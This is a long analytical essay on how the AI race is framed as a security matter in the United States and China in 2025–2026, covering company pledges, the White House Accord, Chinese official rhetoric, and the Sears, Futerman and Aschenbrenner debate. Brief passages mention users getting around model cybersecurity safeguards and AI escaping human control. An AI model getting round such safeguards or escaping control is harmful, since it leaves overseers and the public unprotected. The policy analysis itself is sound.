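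The administration had also been willing to stop a model when it saw a danger. In June 2026 the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that users could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. Garekar notes that it had to use export control law because no AI safety law existed. The ban is hard to reconcile with the idea that officials had put speed above everything else, since it was more drastic than anything Amodei proposed in September and they imposed it despite the race with China.

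### Explaining the companies' motives

Sacks accused the companies of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that established firms can handle but newer rivals cannot. He also pointed out that a company could face enormous product liability claims if its model enabled a damaging cyberattack. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, their appeal was either regulatory capture or "an election-season psyop".

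Trump's attack does not fit well with the accusation that AI companies are asking for strong regulation to protect their profits. He asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy", and regulation that ruined the companies would not protect their profits.

Critics who favoured regulation were also suspicious of Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with him that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but observed that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf concluded that Amodei should have less power over the pace of AI, while Sacks, who shared the suspicion, drew the opposite conclusion that the government should leave the matter to the companies.

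Amodei had expected the charge. He wrote that Anthropic had supported regulation even when people accused it of regulatory capture, and he committed the company to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. According to *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026), OpenAI made the same commitment. Altman also postponed OpenAI's sale of shares, saying the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private.

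None of this quite meets Sacks's dare, because a company can admit evaluators and still develop models as fast as before. Postponing a share sale costs more, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Anthropic had also dropped an earlier pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, as The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) points out. Sacks was asking for that kind of pledge, which would have bound only Anthropic.

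The better reply to Sacks is that if one of four leading companies slowed down alone, the other three would still reach the dangerous capabilities at about the same time, and the cautious company would have less influence over what happened next. This is a sound argument for a rule that applies to all of them. But it is also the race argument, with a competitor in San Francisco instead of one in Beijing, and any company could use it as an excuse not to slow down first.

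Commercial motives explain the employees' behaviour less well. Coxon gave up his job and accused his employer of caring too much about winning, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. In any case, we can't tell from motives whether the danger is real, because a company can profit from a true warning.

### From "hoax" to accord

Two weeks after calling the fears a hoax, Trump hosted the companies at the White House. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term Trump now wanted officials to use for AI. The companies agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It created no legal duties,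 although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

The accord resembles the first step of Amodei's plan but omits the second. The companies accepted more scrutiny, and Basu summed up the other terms as an instruction to press ahead. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start". Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility, as he had said all along they should.

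On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said its purpose was to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

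Putting an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy looks like a step towards treating AI as an emergency. Representative Lori Trahan had warned against something similar in September, when she said her own bill would place AI safety in the Commerce Department instead of leaving it "buried inside the national security apparatus". But Trump told the task force to coordinate and consult, and its members are to hear from consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations as well as AI companies, so it could as easily bring more people into the debate as shut them out.

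Trump's tone softened further early in November, when he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). This is close to the limit Amodei had set in September, so by then the two men disagreed mainly about how much of the lead to give up for safety and whether the law should require it. On November 19, though, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

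Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30, the same day that OpenAI's leaders called for agreed limits on AI capabilities. He reported that embedded evaluators had started work at Anthropic and outlined a federal law that would require them across the industry, along with risk assessments, audits and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He still rejected a full pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". The companies had let in outside evaluators that autumn, but a legal duty to do so and legal limits on speed were still only proposals.

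## How is the AI race presented in China?

American politicians who invoke the AI race usually name China as the rival. China's leaders did not describe the United States that way in their main public speeches of 2025 and 2026, though Chinese military scholars have come closer to doing so. The Chinese government also uses the language of security at home, but for purposes that have little to do with avoiding safety review.

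### Speaking to the world

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a rare public speech on AI. According to the official English version, *Full text* (Xi, 2026), he wanted AI to be "always under human control" and called for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems. He did not say that China might fall behind or that falling behind would destroy it, and he set no deadline. His only reference to the United States was to the New Hampshire workshop where researchers proposed the idea of AI 70 years earlier. The speech does not meet the three-question test for a securitizing move, and the measures Xi proposed are closer to riskification.

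Xi also urged countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI". He probably had American chip export controls in mind, although he did not mention them. Arguing that a subject does not belong under national security is an attempt at desecuritization, and it would benefit China, whose companies want the chips. Premier Li Qiang made a similar argument at the same conference a year earlier, days after Trump published his AI Action Plan. Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reports that Li wanted countries to weigh AI development against its security risks.

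Both men were speaking to foreign governments. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on Xi's speech, Johanna Costigan argues that Beijing was seeking partners outside the West. Kendra Schaefer adds that the popularity of Chinese open-source models gives China a chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. A leader seeking such partners has little reason to tell them that AI is a struggle for survival against America.

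Xi has said more about AI to the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's highest bodies, but outsiders see only summaries. According to the state news agency's summary of an April 2025 session, Xi told his colleagues to face up to China's gaps in AI and to rely on the country's own strength to close them. This is a warning about falling behind, but in the summary Xi did not say that national survival depended on closing those gaps.

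A stronger statement circulates in English. Bartley (2025) writes in *China's AI Development Trajectory* that Xi publicly committed China to "wrest technological supremacy from the United States". Bartley cites two Western research reports rather than a speech, so the words may be a paraphrase. Even if they are Xi's own, failing to win supremacy would not necessarily stop China from governing itself.

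### Securitization without a vote

The lack of a public claim proves less in China than in the United States, because China's leaders do not need to win over voters or an independent legislature. *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation* (Vuori, 2008) adapts securitization theory to such systems, using examples from Chinese politics.

Vuori's main point is that people make security claims for several purposes, and getting permission to break a rule is only one of them. *Chinese Macrosecuritization* lists putting an issue on the agenda, legitimating future or past acts, control, and deterrence. For example, an engineer at a state laboratory might warn that American AI threatens the country in order to get the attention of leaders who have been ignoring the subject. The leaders might repeat the warning to prepare people for a drastic measure, or to justify one they have already taken.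 They can also use it to deter a foreign government by making clear what China would treat as a matter of survival. If they address it to provincial officials, it can serve as a means of control, because an official who is then slow to act looks disloyal.

For Vuori, the audience depends on the speaker's purpose, because it has to be a group that can give the speaker what they want. The engineer needs the leadership to listen, while a leader who wants control needs subordinates to obey, and neither needs a vote.

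Security language about a single issue can serve several of these purposes in turn, as it did during the Beijing protests of 1989, one of the cases in Vuori (2011), *How to Do Security with Words*. In April the party's newspaper warned the students to stop by condemning their movement as "turmoil". In May the government declared martial law. On June 9, after soldiers had killed protesters in the city, Deng Xiaoping addressed the troops and defended what they had done. His speech came too late to authorize the use of force, but it could still justify it.

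Vuori also adjusts the idea of normal politics. The Chinese party-state can politicize anything, but it does not treat everything as a question of survival. Extraordinary measures, which Vuori calls "special politics," are those that go beyond how the party ordinarily rules.

This partly answers Stritzel's doubt about applying a model of speaker and audience to a dictatorship. But Vuori also counts "controlled silence" as a possible sign of success, and silence may come from fear as easily as from agreement. This is less of a problem when the purpose is control, because the speaker then wants obedience and doesn't need belief, and outsiders can often see whether officials obeyed.

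### Mobilizing provinces and companies

In *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Zeng (2021) examined official Chinese statements about AI and concluded that the central government was securitizing it to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Zeng thinks long-standing anxiety about China's technology, the party's concern for its own hold on power, and tension with other great powers made this easier. Zeng also argues that security language helps convince people at home but could turn AI policy inward and nationalistic, which would damage the industry the government wants to build.

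Local governments were part of the intended audience for this mobilization, but they accepted the claim behind it only in part. In its 2017 AI plan, the central government told them to "forcefully develop new AI industries". According to Bartley, many took this as permission to compete with one another, and they put the economic potential of AI ahead of the centre's concern with security. In July 2025, Xi publicly criticized local governments for "reckless investment" in strategic industries, so eight years after the plan they were still using a national priority to pursue local growth.

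Bartley argues that American export bans caused Beijing to securitize AI further and take more control from the provinces. The argument is plausible, but the dates don't fit well. Bartley's source for the effect of the bans is Zeng's 2021 article, which appeared before the United States imposed broad controls on AI chips in October 2022. One of the two documents Bartley cites as evidence of a shift "since 2022" dates from July 2021. Liu and Tan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Authority*, trace the "comprehensive securitization" of Chinese science and technology policy to 2012, the year Xi became party leader. If they are right, the chip controls may have strengthened the trend but cannot have started it.

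### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses a single word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) asked whether governments that use the same AI safety vocabulary mean the same thing by it. They compared official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the European Union's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

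They moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. They then linked pairs of terms that did so more often than chance would predict, and made an exception to keep very common terms such as "AI" and "safety" in the network. Their measure, normalized pointwise mutual information (NPMI), compares how often two terms share a window, p(x,y), with how often they would do so if they were unrelated, p(x)p(y):

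NPMI = log[p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))] / −log p(x,y)

A score of 0 means the terms are unrelated, and a score of 1 means neither appears without the other. Guo and Zhang also calculated two kinds of centrality. A term's degree centrality is the share of the other terms in the network that it is linked to. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with well-connected terms.

| | European Union | United States | China |
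|---|---|---|---|
| Highest degree centrality | "high risk" (0.367) | "risk" (0.388) | *anquan* (0.286) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | "conformity assessment" (0.455) | "education" (0.437) | generated content (0.484) |
| Term closest to "safety" or *anquan* (NPMI) | "health" (0.517) | "robustness" (0.383) | "stability" (0.242) |

One study concludes that the EU, the United States and China regulate different things under the same name. The EU certifies AI as a product, the United States manages the risks of AI systems sector by sector, and China treats AI as infrastructure that the state has to keep stable. The study calls *anquan* ("safety" or "security") a "super-node" because it is the only term that directly connects technical words such as "model" and "data" with political ones such as "society" and "governance".

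Their results fit Zeng's point about the party's hold on power. The terms with the highest eigenvector centrality in the Chinese texts concern generated content and its labelling, so officials seem to worry a great deal about the content AI systems generate for Chinese citizens. That worry gives them a reason to test models before release, and "testing" and "filing" are among the terms closest to *anquan*. In China, security language therefore often supports review, while American politicians have used talk of the race to argue against it.

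The figures are weaker evidence than they look. The degree scores are consistent with networks of 50 terms, in which *anquan* would have links to 14 of the other 49, fewer than the 18 for "high risk" in the EU and the 19 for "risk" in the United States. Because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", a fairer comparison would first merge those two words in the English texts.

Some of the results also depend on words that occur only a few times. A word that occurs once appears in 15 successive windows. In the American texts, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in exactly 15 windows, so the finding that Americans understand safety as technical performance seems to rest on a single use of each word. "Stability" appears in 135 windows of the Chinese texts, or roughly nine uses.

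Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts record an ideal and that enforcement may differ. The American texts include an order that Trump has since revoked. A network of words also cannot show whether officials fear losing a race. Guo and Zhang go too far when they say their findings invalidate the premise that the powers are competing over a single asset, because two governments can regulate chatbots differently and still compete for the same chips and engineers.

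### What Beijing overhears

Americans who talk about the AI race are usually addressing other Americans, but their claims would help to create that race if Chinese leaders believed them. Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* points out that China "is an audience too". It argues that if Chinese leaders came to think that a country left behind in AI faces permanent subjugation, their logical response would be to catch up or, if they could not, to try to stop AI development altogether.

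This argument is about what might happen, and a government that hears a rival's security claim has other choices. In Vuori's account, it can adopt the claim, try to change it, discuss the issue without the language of security, or try to get the issue off the agenda. Xi's speech in Shanghai mostly fits the third option. *What is behind the rise of 'China AI threat' narrative* (Global Times, 2025), a column in the state-run newspaper, mocked the claim and compared American fear of China to "an endless drama with infinite sequels". The column shows that Chinese commentators hear American race talk, but not that they believe it.

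The best evidence that anyone in China has adopted a similar view comes from writers on military affairs. Zeng (2025), in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, studied 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, most of them by officers, defence engineers and academics. Ninety mentioned the United States, which came up more often than all other countries combined. The subject attracted little interest until 2015, shortly after the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy for keeping its military lead through new technology. Interest grew further in 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go and the White House published two papers on AI strategy. China issued a national plan in July 2017, and some foreign analysts thought it closely resembled the American documents.

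Some of these writers came close to making a race claim. Wang Li, who worked for a state electronics company, wrote in 2017 that "being backward means being under the control of others". Hu Xiaofeng of the National Defence University had warned a year earlier that "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up". Together they described a threat to self-government and a point of no return, but they called for more research, which breaks no rules. Li Hao and Du Yanbo disagreed with the general mood and warned that introducing AI hastily could bring the army "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder", but Zeng found few such warnings.

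The articles are not official policy, and people who choose to write about military AI tend to believe in it. The writers were reacting mainly to American plans and achievements, not to American speeches about a race. AlphaGo's wins at Go alarmed them.

*ChatGPT as a security threat* (Zeng, 2025) argues that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about falling behind and about ideological control, and that the government responded by both regulating and promoting generative AI. The success of the Chinese company DeepSeek then caused similar anxiety in the United States. Zeng describes this as a security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, even if nobody makes a speech.

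There is good evidence that American technology and strategy papers have influenced Chinese thinking, but very little that American rhetoric has done so independently. To separate their effects, researchers would need periods in which one changed without the other, such as several months of alarming speeches in Washington with no new export controls or striking new model. They would also need records, most of them secret, of what Chinese leaders said to each other in those months.

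### Who counts as the threat?

Talk of an AI race may persuade Americans partly because of how they already picture China. Kerry McInerney, a scholar of AI ethics who followed American coverage of the race through daily news alerts in 2022 and 2023, argued in 2024 that it relies on old racial stereotypes. Commentators often described a rivalry between governments as a clash between Confucian and Judeo-Christian civilizations. They also revived the image of a technologically advanced but untrustworthy Asia, which many Americans had applied to Japan in the 1980s. McInerney calls this the "Yellow Techno-Peril", after the much older racist idea of a "Yellow Peril" from the East.

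McInerney has identified what securitization theory calls a facilitating condition, since listeners who already think of China as alien and devious will ask for less proof that it is a threat. This could help explain why people in Washington sometimes invoke China instead of making an argument. Capelouto (2026) reports in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* that allies of the American technology industry criticized Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting two Chinese scholars on a panel about the "existential threat" from AI.

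McInerney also discusses Chinese Americans, whom the theory tends to overlook. They belong to the nation that a claim about an AI race is supposed to protect, yet others may treat them as part of the threat. From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage. McInerney cites an MIT Technology Review investigation, which found that 88% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. Asking which nation a speaker wants to protect is therefore not enough, because the speaker may have only some of its members in mind.

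McInerney closely reads selected coverage but does not compare it with how American media write about Russia. This evidence also cannot show that racial imagery made anyone more willing to give up safety review. Americans have other reasons to distrust the Chinese government, including its treatment of the Uyghurs, which McInerney acknowledges. The United States also ran a long arms race against the Soviet Union without these stereotypes, so people can claim that there is a race without using them. The stereotypes may still make such a claim harder to question. As McInerney argues, people who believe that two civilizations are naturally opposed will see little point in cooperating.

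## Does protecting the nation get in the way of protecting humanity?

An AI system that escaped human control would endanger Americans and Chinese alike, so a government that wants to protect its own people would seem to have every reason to protect everyone else too. Nathan Sears, a Canadian scholar of international relations, found that great powers often fail to act on this reasoning and instead treat a danger to humanity as a contest with each other, which leaves the danger in place. Other writers have since used Sears's argument to criticize Leopold Aschenbrenner, a prominent advocate of winning the AI race. The conflict Sears identified between protecting the nation and protecting humanity is real, but it depends heavily on what a government does in the nation's name.

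### Security above the state

The Copenhagen School first concentrated on what it calls the middle level of world politics, where states and similar groups deal with one another. In *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, Buzan and Wæver (2009) recall two reasons for expecting most securitization to happen there: states can easily present each other as threats, and speakers struggle to find an audience for claims about the individual or the international system as a whole.

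A French president who warns of a threat to France can address voters who think of themselves as French and a parliament that can fund a response. A warning about a threat to humanity may reach billions of people, but no institution can accept it on behalf of them all. In Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's reading of the 2009 article, nations and civilizations may also be more durable referent objects because each faces a clearly defined opponent, or "other", which strengthens its members' sense of belonging. Humanity has no such opponent, unless people come to see AI itself as one.

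Buzan and Wæver introduced the term macrosecuritization for what happens between the level of states and the level of the whole system. One very large security claim covers many smaller ones, and they call this pattern a security constellation. During the Cold War, a government fighting a local rebellion could present it as part of the struggle against communism and ask for American weapons. The larger claim could also restrain smaller quarrels. Greece and Turkey, for example, both stayed in NATO despite their conflict over Cyprus.

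The Cold War shows that people will rally to something larger than a state, but it is weak evidence that they would rally to humanity as a whole, because each side had the other as an enemy.

### Why great powers fail to act

Sears defended a dissertation on this problem at the University of Toronto in October 2022 (Lecavalier, 2023). The dissertation describes two narratives that compete whenever people recognize a danger to the whole species. In "humanity securitization", the danger itself is the threat, and the remedies are mutual restraint, shared control and limits on what each state may do. In national securitization, the threat is another state, and the remedies are military strength and deterrence.

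No world authority can choose between these narratives, so in Sears's theory the great powers decide the outcome. They have to agree that the danger threatens everyone and takes priority over their other concerns. Sears calls the usual result "macrosecuritization failure", in which someone with the standing to speak warns of a threat to humanity and offers a way out, but states do too little to remove the danger.

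Three variables help determine which narrative prevails. The first is the stability of the distribution of power among states. A government that expects the balance to last loses little by giving up a weapon, but if a rival is rising quickly, the same restraint looks like surrender. The second is the power and interests of the domestic actors who try to persuade the state, such as scientists on one side and the armed forces on the other. The third is what leaders believe, such as whether a president fears the bomb more than the Soviet Union.

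Sears studied three cases in detail. The first was the attempt to control atomic energy between 1942 and 1946. The idea of protecting humanity had a promising start, as leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control. In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. The plan failed, partly because the Soviet Union would not give up building a bomb while the United States still had its own. National securitization prevailed over efforts to protect humanity, and an arms race followed.

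*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on Sears's work, places more weight on disagreement about the danger itself. According to the author's summary, *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Truman was only half persuaded by the case for international control, and Stalin seems never to have considered it. By the time most people recognized the danger, governments had organized their defences around the bomb, and eliminating it had become difficult and expensive. The risk of nuclear war in any one year also looked fairly low, so each generation could leave the problem to the next. AI might become locked in the same way if every new model brings large profits and only a little extra risk.

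Negotiations for the Biological Weapons Convention, held between 1968 and 1972, went better. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to ban a whole class of weapons in the middle of the Cold War, so rivalry does not always prevent agreement. The convention was still only a partial success, because it had no inspection system and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing it.

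In the third case, AI since 2014, Sears found that states had mostly treated the technology as a route to national supremacy, despite warnings about the danger to humanity. But Sears finished the dissertation just before the release of ChatGPT, so it could not cover the 2023 extinction statement or the companies' 2026 call for a slowdown.

### Aschenbrenner's case for winning

*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that "the free world's very survival will be at stake" in the race to AGI. The argument starts from Aschenbrenner's forecast that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and that hundreds of millions of AIs would then do AI research, making a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. This "intelligence explosion" would produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.

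Aschenbrenner compares the military consequences to the 1991 Gulf War, in which the US-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. If superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be equally decisive. Such a lead might even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them.

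In this account, China could catch up by making adequate chips, building power stations faster than the United States and stealing American algorithms. A dictator with superintelligence could also replace soldiers and police with obedient machines, removing the risk of coups and uprisings that threatened earlier dictatorships. Aschenbrenner worries about this because he wants to preserve societies that can discover and correct their mistakes, not because he claims that "our values are better". He is unsure which values are right.

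His argument is also about safety. Nobody yet knows how to reliably control AI much smarter than people, and Aschenbrenner accepts that failure could be catastrophic. In a close race, each side would abandon caution for fear of losing. A country one or two years ahead would have time to pause for an extra six months of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Aschenbrenner wants developers to be willing to devote a large share of their computing power to this work. He also thinks American leadership is the only realistic way to set up a system that stops superintelligence from spreading to other states.

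Aschenbrenner's essay meets the first two parts of the three-question test for a securitizing move. He names a threat to survival and a close deadline, since he expects China to steal the key algorithms unless American companies improve their security "very soon". It is less clear whether the essay meets the third part. He expects the government to run an AGI project in secure facilities by 2027 or 2028, which would take the most important decisions out of public debate. But he also asks for more safety work, so his claim about the race bears on public deliberation much more than on safety review.

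### Who is to be protected?

Gideon Futerman, who writes about catastrophic risks, applied Sears's theory to the essay in July 2024 and counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Three of the seven uses of "existential" described a race with China, and only one clearly referred to a danger that AI poses to everyone. When Aschenbrenner mentions a duty to humanity, he puts the free world first. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also classified the essay as national securitization in their study of American texts.

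The free world is larger than any nation, so the essay could count as a macrosecuritization like those of the Cold War. Futerman accepts that Aschenbrenner may sincerely want to benefit everyone by defending liberal values, but thinks this would look the same in practice as defending the United States. Futerman seems right about the remedies, since Aschenbrenner wants an American project and an American lead.

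The word counts are less reliable as evidence of what Aschenbrenner fears. He devotes a chapter to controlling superhuman AI, a problem that affects everyone, but he mostly writes there of "failure" and "catastrophe" without mentioning humanity. Futerman quotes him as saying that the scenario that most keeps him up at night is an adversary stealing an automated AI researcher. Yet in the chapter on control, Aschenbrenner writes that "what really keeps me up at night is the intelligence explosion". He apparently worries about both, and he proposes to deal with the danger to humanity by making one country stronger.

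### Can an essay start a race?

Futerman's larger claim is that Aschenbrenner's essay helps to create the race it describes as inevitable, by persuading people to expect it. If officials believe that the nation cannot survive without superintelligence, they will hurry to build it, and foreign governments that notice will have reason to hurry too.

Futerman also argues that if AGI requires an enormous national mobilization, as Aschenbrenner forecasts, slowing down should be fairly easy, because governments need only decline to organize one. This argument is now much weaker. According to Amodei, AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors by September 2026, and private companies had got that far without the government project Aschenbrenner predicted.

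There is little evidence that the essay itself changed policy. Five months after it appeared, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The timing suggests the essay may have influenced the commissioners, but they were already worried about China's technology and might have made the same recommendation anyway. One reader of Futerman's critique suggested that military and economic incentives could matter at least as much as rhetoric. Futerman himself was unsure how seriously people outside the AI safety community took Aschenbrenner.

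### Would anyone spend the lead?

The answer depends mainly on what a country would do with a lead in AI. The time it gains for safety is the length of the lead multiplied by the share its leaders are willing to give up. If a country is 12 months ahead and gives up half of that, it gains six months. Suppose that treating AI as a matter of national survival doubles the lead to 24 months but makes leaders willing to give up only a fifth of it. The country then gains less than five months.

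Aschenbrenner argues that a determined national effort would lengthen the lead. Futerman thinks it would also make leaders willing to give up a smaller share of that lead, because people who have learned to see supremacy as necessary for survival will not easily sacrifice any of it. Security officials would make the decisions in private, and advocates of caution would lose influence. To use the lead as Aschenbrenner intends, the government would have to desecuritize AI just as it became most powerful.

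Events in 2026 offer some support to both. Anthropic gave up some of its lead for safety when it held back Mythos Preview. But Trump at first rejected Amodei's proposal to give up part of the American lead over China, although by November he was willing to accept some guardrails. Neither episode involved a secret national project, in which outsiders would have found it much harder to argue for caution.

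Aschenbrenner's claim about nuclear weapons also implies that racing for safety could start a war. If a nuclear-armed rival believes that American superintelligence will soon be able to disarm it, the rival has a reason to attack before the system is ready. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells similarly warn that states might strike a competitor's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable advantage.

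Futerman is more hopeful, arguing that both sides might prefer that nobody build superintelligence, since neither could be sure of winning the race or surviving the other's reaction. The Baruch plan failed partly because one side already had the bomb, whereas nobody has superintelligence yet. Each government would still need to be confident that the other was not cheating. Dodge and Hochberg's objection to inspections applies less to a limit on training, because inspectors could look for very large data centres instead of judging what each model was for.

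### How much can the history prove?

Futerman's warning relies heavily on Sears's historical record, and readers raised a fair objection to how he used it. Futerman had written that national securitization is dangerous by definition if it leads to macrosecuritization failure. But Sears's definition of failure includes an inadequate response to the threat, so the premise already contains part of the conclusion. Futerman conceded that he had worded the point badly and that the definition is slippery, since states might reduce a danger effectively even though nobody had succeeded in macrosecuritizing it.

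Researchers can answer this objection by measuring separately which narrative prevailed, whether the great powers agreed, and whether the danger fell. The argument would then be a causal claim that evidence could contradict. A government that reduced a global danger while pursuing its own security would be evidence against it.

The Biological Weapons Convention comes close to being such a case. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells say that states dismantled their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the treaty. The United States wanted to keep such weapons from spreading to its adversaries, and by giving up its own programme it lowered the risk for everyone. The sequence was not quite that simple, because Britain had proposed a treaty in 1968, the year before President Nixon renounced the American programme. Still, national self-interest helped to produce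 one of the best outcomes on Sears's list.

The number of cases is also small. If each of Sears's three variables can be favourable or unfavourable, there are eight possible combinations, and three detailed cases cannot cover them. Sears also considered other dangers, including nuclear winter, the ozone hole and climate change, but in less depth. Those cases make the theory more plausible but do little to separate the effects of the three variables.

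A simpler explanation also fits the two older cases. Governments may have banned the weapons they could most easily do without, whatever narrative they used. Generals found nuclear weapons extremely useful, whereas biological weapons were slow, unpredictable and dangerous to the army using them. AI is more like nuclear weapons in its military usefulness, and it also has enormous commercial uses, so this explanation gives even less reason than Sears's theory to expect an easy agreement.

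Some readers accepted Futerman's criticism of Aschenbrenner but doubted that an agreement to protect humanity was feasible. One thought that outreach to national security officials was the best remaining option, given the political opposition to other measures. Futerman replied, reasonably, that AI should be easier to control than greenhouse gases, because a moratorium would affect far fewer people and the leading companies had already acknowledged the danger. He also noted that governments had drawn up and negotiated the Baruch plan in about a year, but the plan failed, so it is poor evidence of how quickly governments could reach an agreement.

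Futerman's better answer is that national securitization isn't necessarily the next best choice if a global agreement is unlikely. Governments can require tests and incident reports through normal politics, and declaring a struggle for national survival could make those measures harder to keep. Advocates of Aschenbrenner's plan therefore have to show that it is better than both ordinary regulation and a worldwide moratorium.

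None of this shows that Aschenbrenner was wrong about AI. He made empirical claims about how soon AGI would arrive, what a lead would be worth and what China would do, and securitization theory excludes such questions by design. Kannegieter (2024) directly challenged the assumptions behind the timeline. Others disputed particular mechanisms. For instance, Aschenbrenner imagined mouse-sized drones finding and sabotaging a rival's nuclear forces, and one sceptic replied that drones that small could not carry enough battery power to be useful.

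The right policy depends on how these disputes are resolved. If a lead of a few months would let one state permanently dominate all others, the case for seeking that lead is strong, even if saying so encourages a race. Futerman addresses some of these disputes, especially the risk of war and the neglected option of a pause.

### National measures that protect everyone

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells point out that national and global security do not always compete. Adapting a distinction from Buzan and Wæver, they call the link between the two positive when states identify the same threat and want to protect the same thing, and negative when states see each other as the threat. Even a measure aimed at a rival can benefit people elsewhere.

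| Measure | National purpose | Likely effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on what AI models can do in biology, and screening of DNA orders | Prevent an attack at home | Makes a biological attack harder everywhere |
| Better security for model weights | Stop China from copying American models | Keeps dangerous models from criminals and terrorists as well |
| Military use of AI | Gain an advantage over a rival | Encourages rivals to arm and to take less care |
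| Heavy spending to reach transformative AI first | Avoid falling behind | Makes agreements harder and could provoke an attack |

Securing model weights is also one of Aschenbrenner's most urgent demands. A thief who copies the weights gets the finished model without training it, and can remove the developer's safeguards. Even someone who rejects everything Aschenbrenner wrote about the free world could support stronger protection against theft. Futerman supports it, but thinks governments can require it through normal politics.

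Security measures can obstruct safety checks if officials carry them too far. A company can keep its weights in a guarded data centre and still let outside evaluators test the model. If the government classified the whole project, it might exclude those evaluators, and other countries would find it harder to judge whether the work was safe.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the choice of referent object matters less than how a government frames the threat and what it does in response. Cyberattacks, engineered pathogens and uncontrolled AI would harm individual states as well as humanity, so a government could start by protecting its own country and cooperate with others on threats it could not manage alone. This approach is more promising than waiting for states to put humanity first, but it works only as long as officials see the technology as dangerous in their own hands. If they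 see it mainly as a way to defeat a rival, they have little reason to limit it.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security*, reaches a similar conclusion about nuclear weapons. He thinks security for humanity can succeed only if states frame it as part of their own national security. States have good reason to do so, because a nuclear war could destroy those that rely on deterrence to survive. In one war game about Taiwan that he cites, 3 of 15 rounds ended in a strategic nuclear exchange with hundreds of millions of casualties.

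Lewis-Jones suggests that nuclear states nevertheless keep their weapons because they have made them part of their identity, so disarmament would threaten a country's idea of itself as well as its defences. If he is right, showing leaders that a national strategy endangers the nation may not be enough to change their minds. An AI race could create a similar attachment if governments came to see leadership in AI as part of being a great power.

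### Who speaks for humanity?

Putting humanity first also has dangers. In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) respond to an earlier article in which Sears proposed a security policy centred on human survival. They argue that anyone who declares humanity under threat is making a securitizing move, just like a president who declares the nation under threat. The speaker claims to know who belongs to humanity, what endangers it and which emergency measures would save it.

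No election gives anyone the authority to act for humanity. Hobson and Corry fear that powerful states would pursue their own interests while claiming to act for the species, and that a "global security elite" would carry out the policy within existing international hierarchies. They also point out that people have committed much violence in the name of humanity and civilization. The Copenhagen School's account of security grew out of the practices of sovereign states, so applying it to the whole planet could bring in the secrecy and emergency powers of national security without the limits that national politics places on them.

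Aschenbrenner's plan illustrates the problem, although Hobson and Corry wrote before he published it. He proposes that the United States develop superintelligence first and then lead an effort to stop it from spreading. Americans might see this as protecting everyone, but a government in Beijing or Delhi could reasonably see a permanent American monopoly. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty already divides the world this way. It recognizes five states as nuclear powers and bars its other members from having nuclear weapons, and India has always refused to join.

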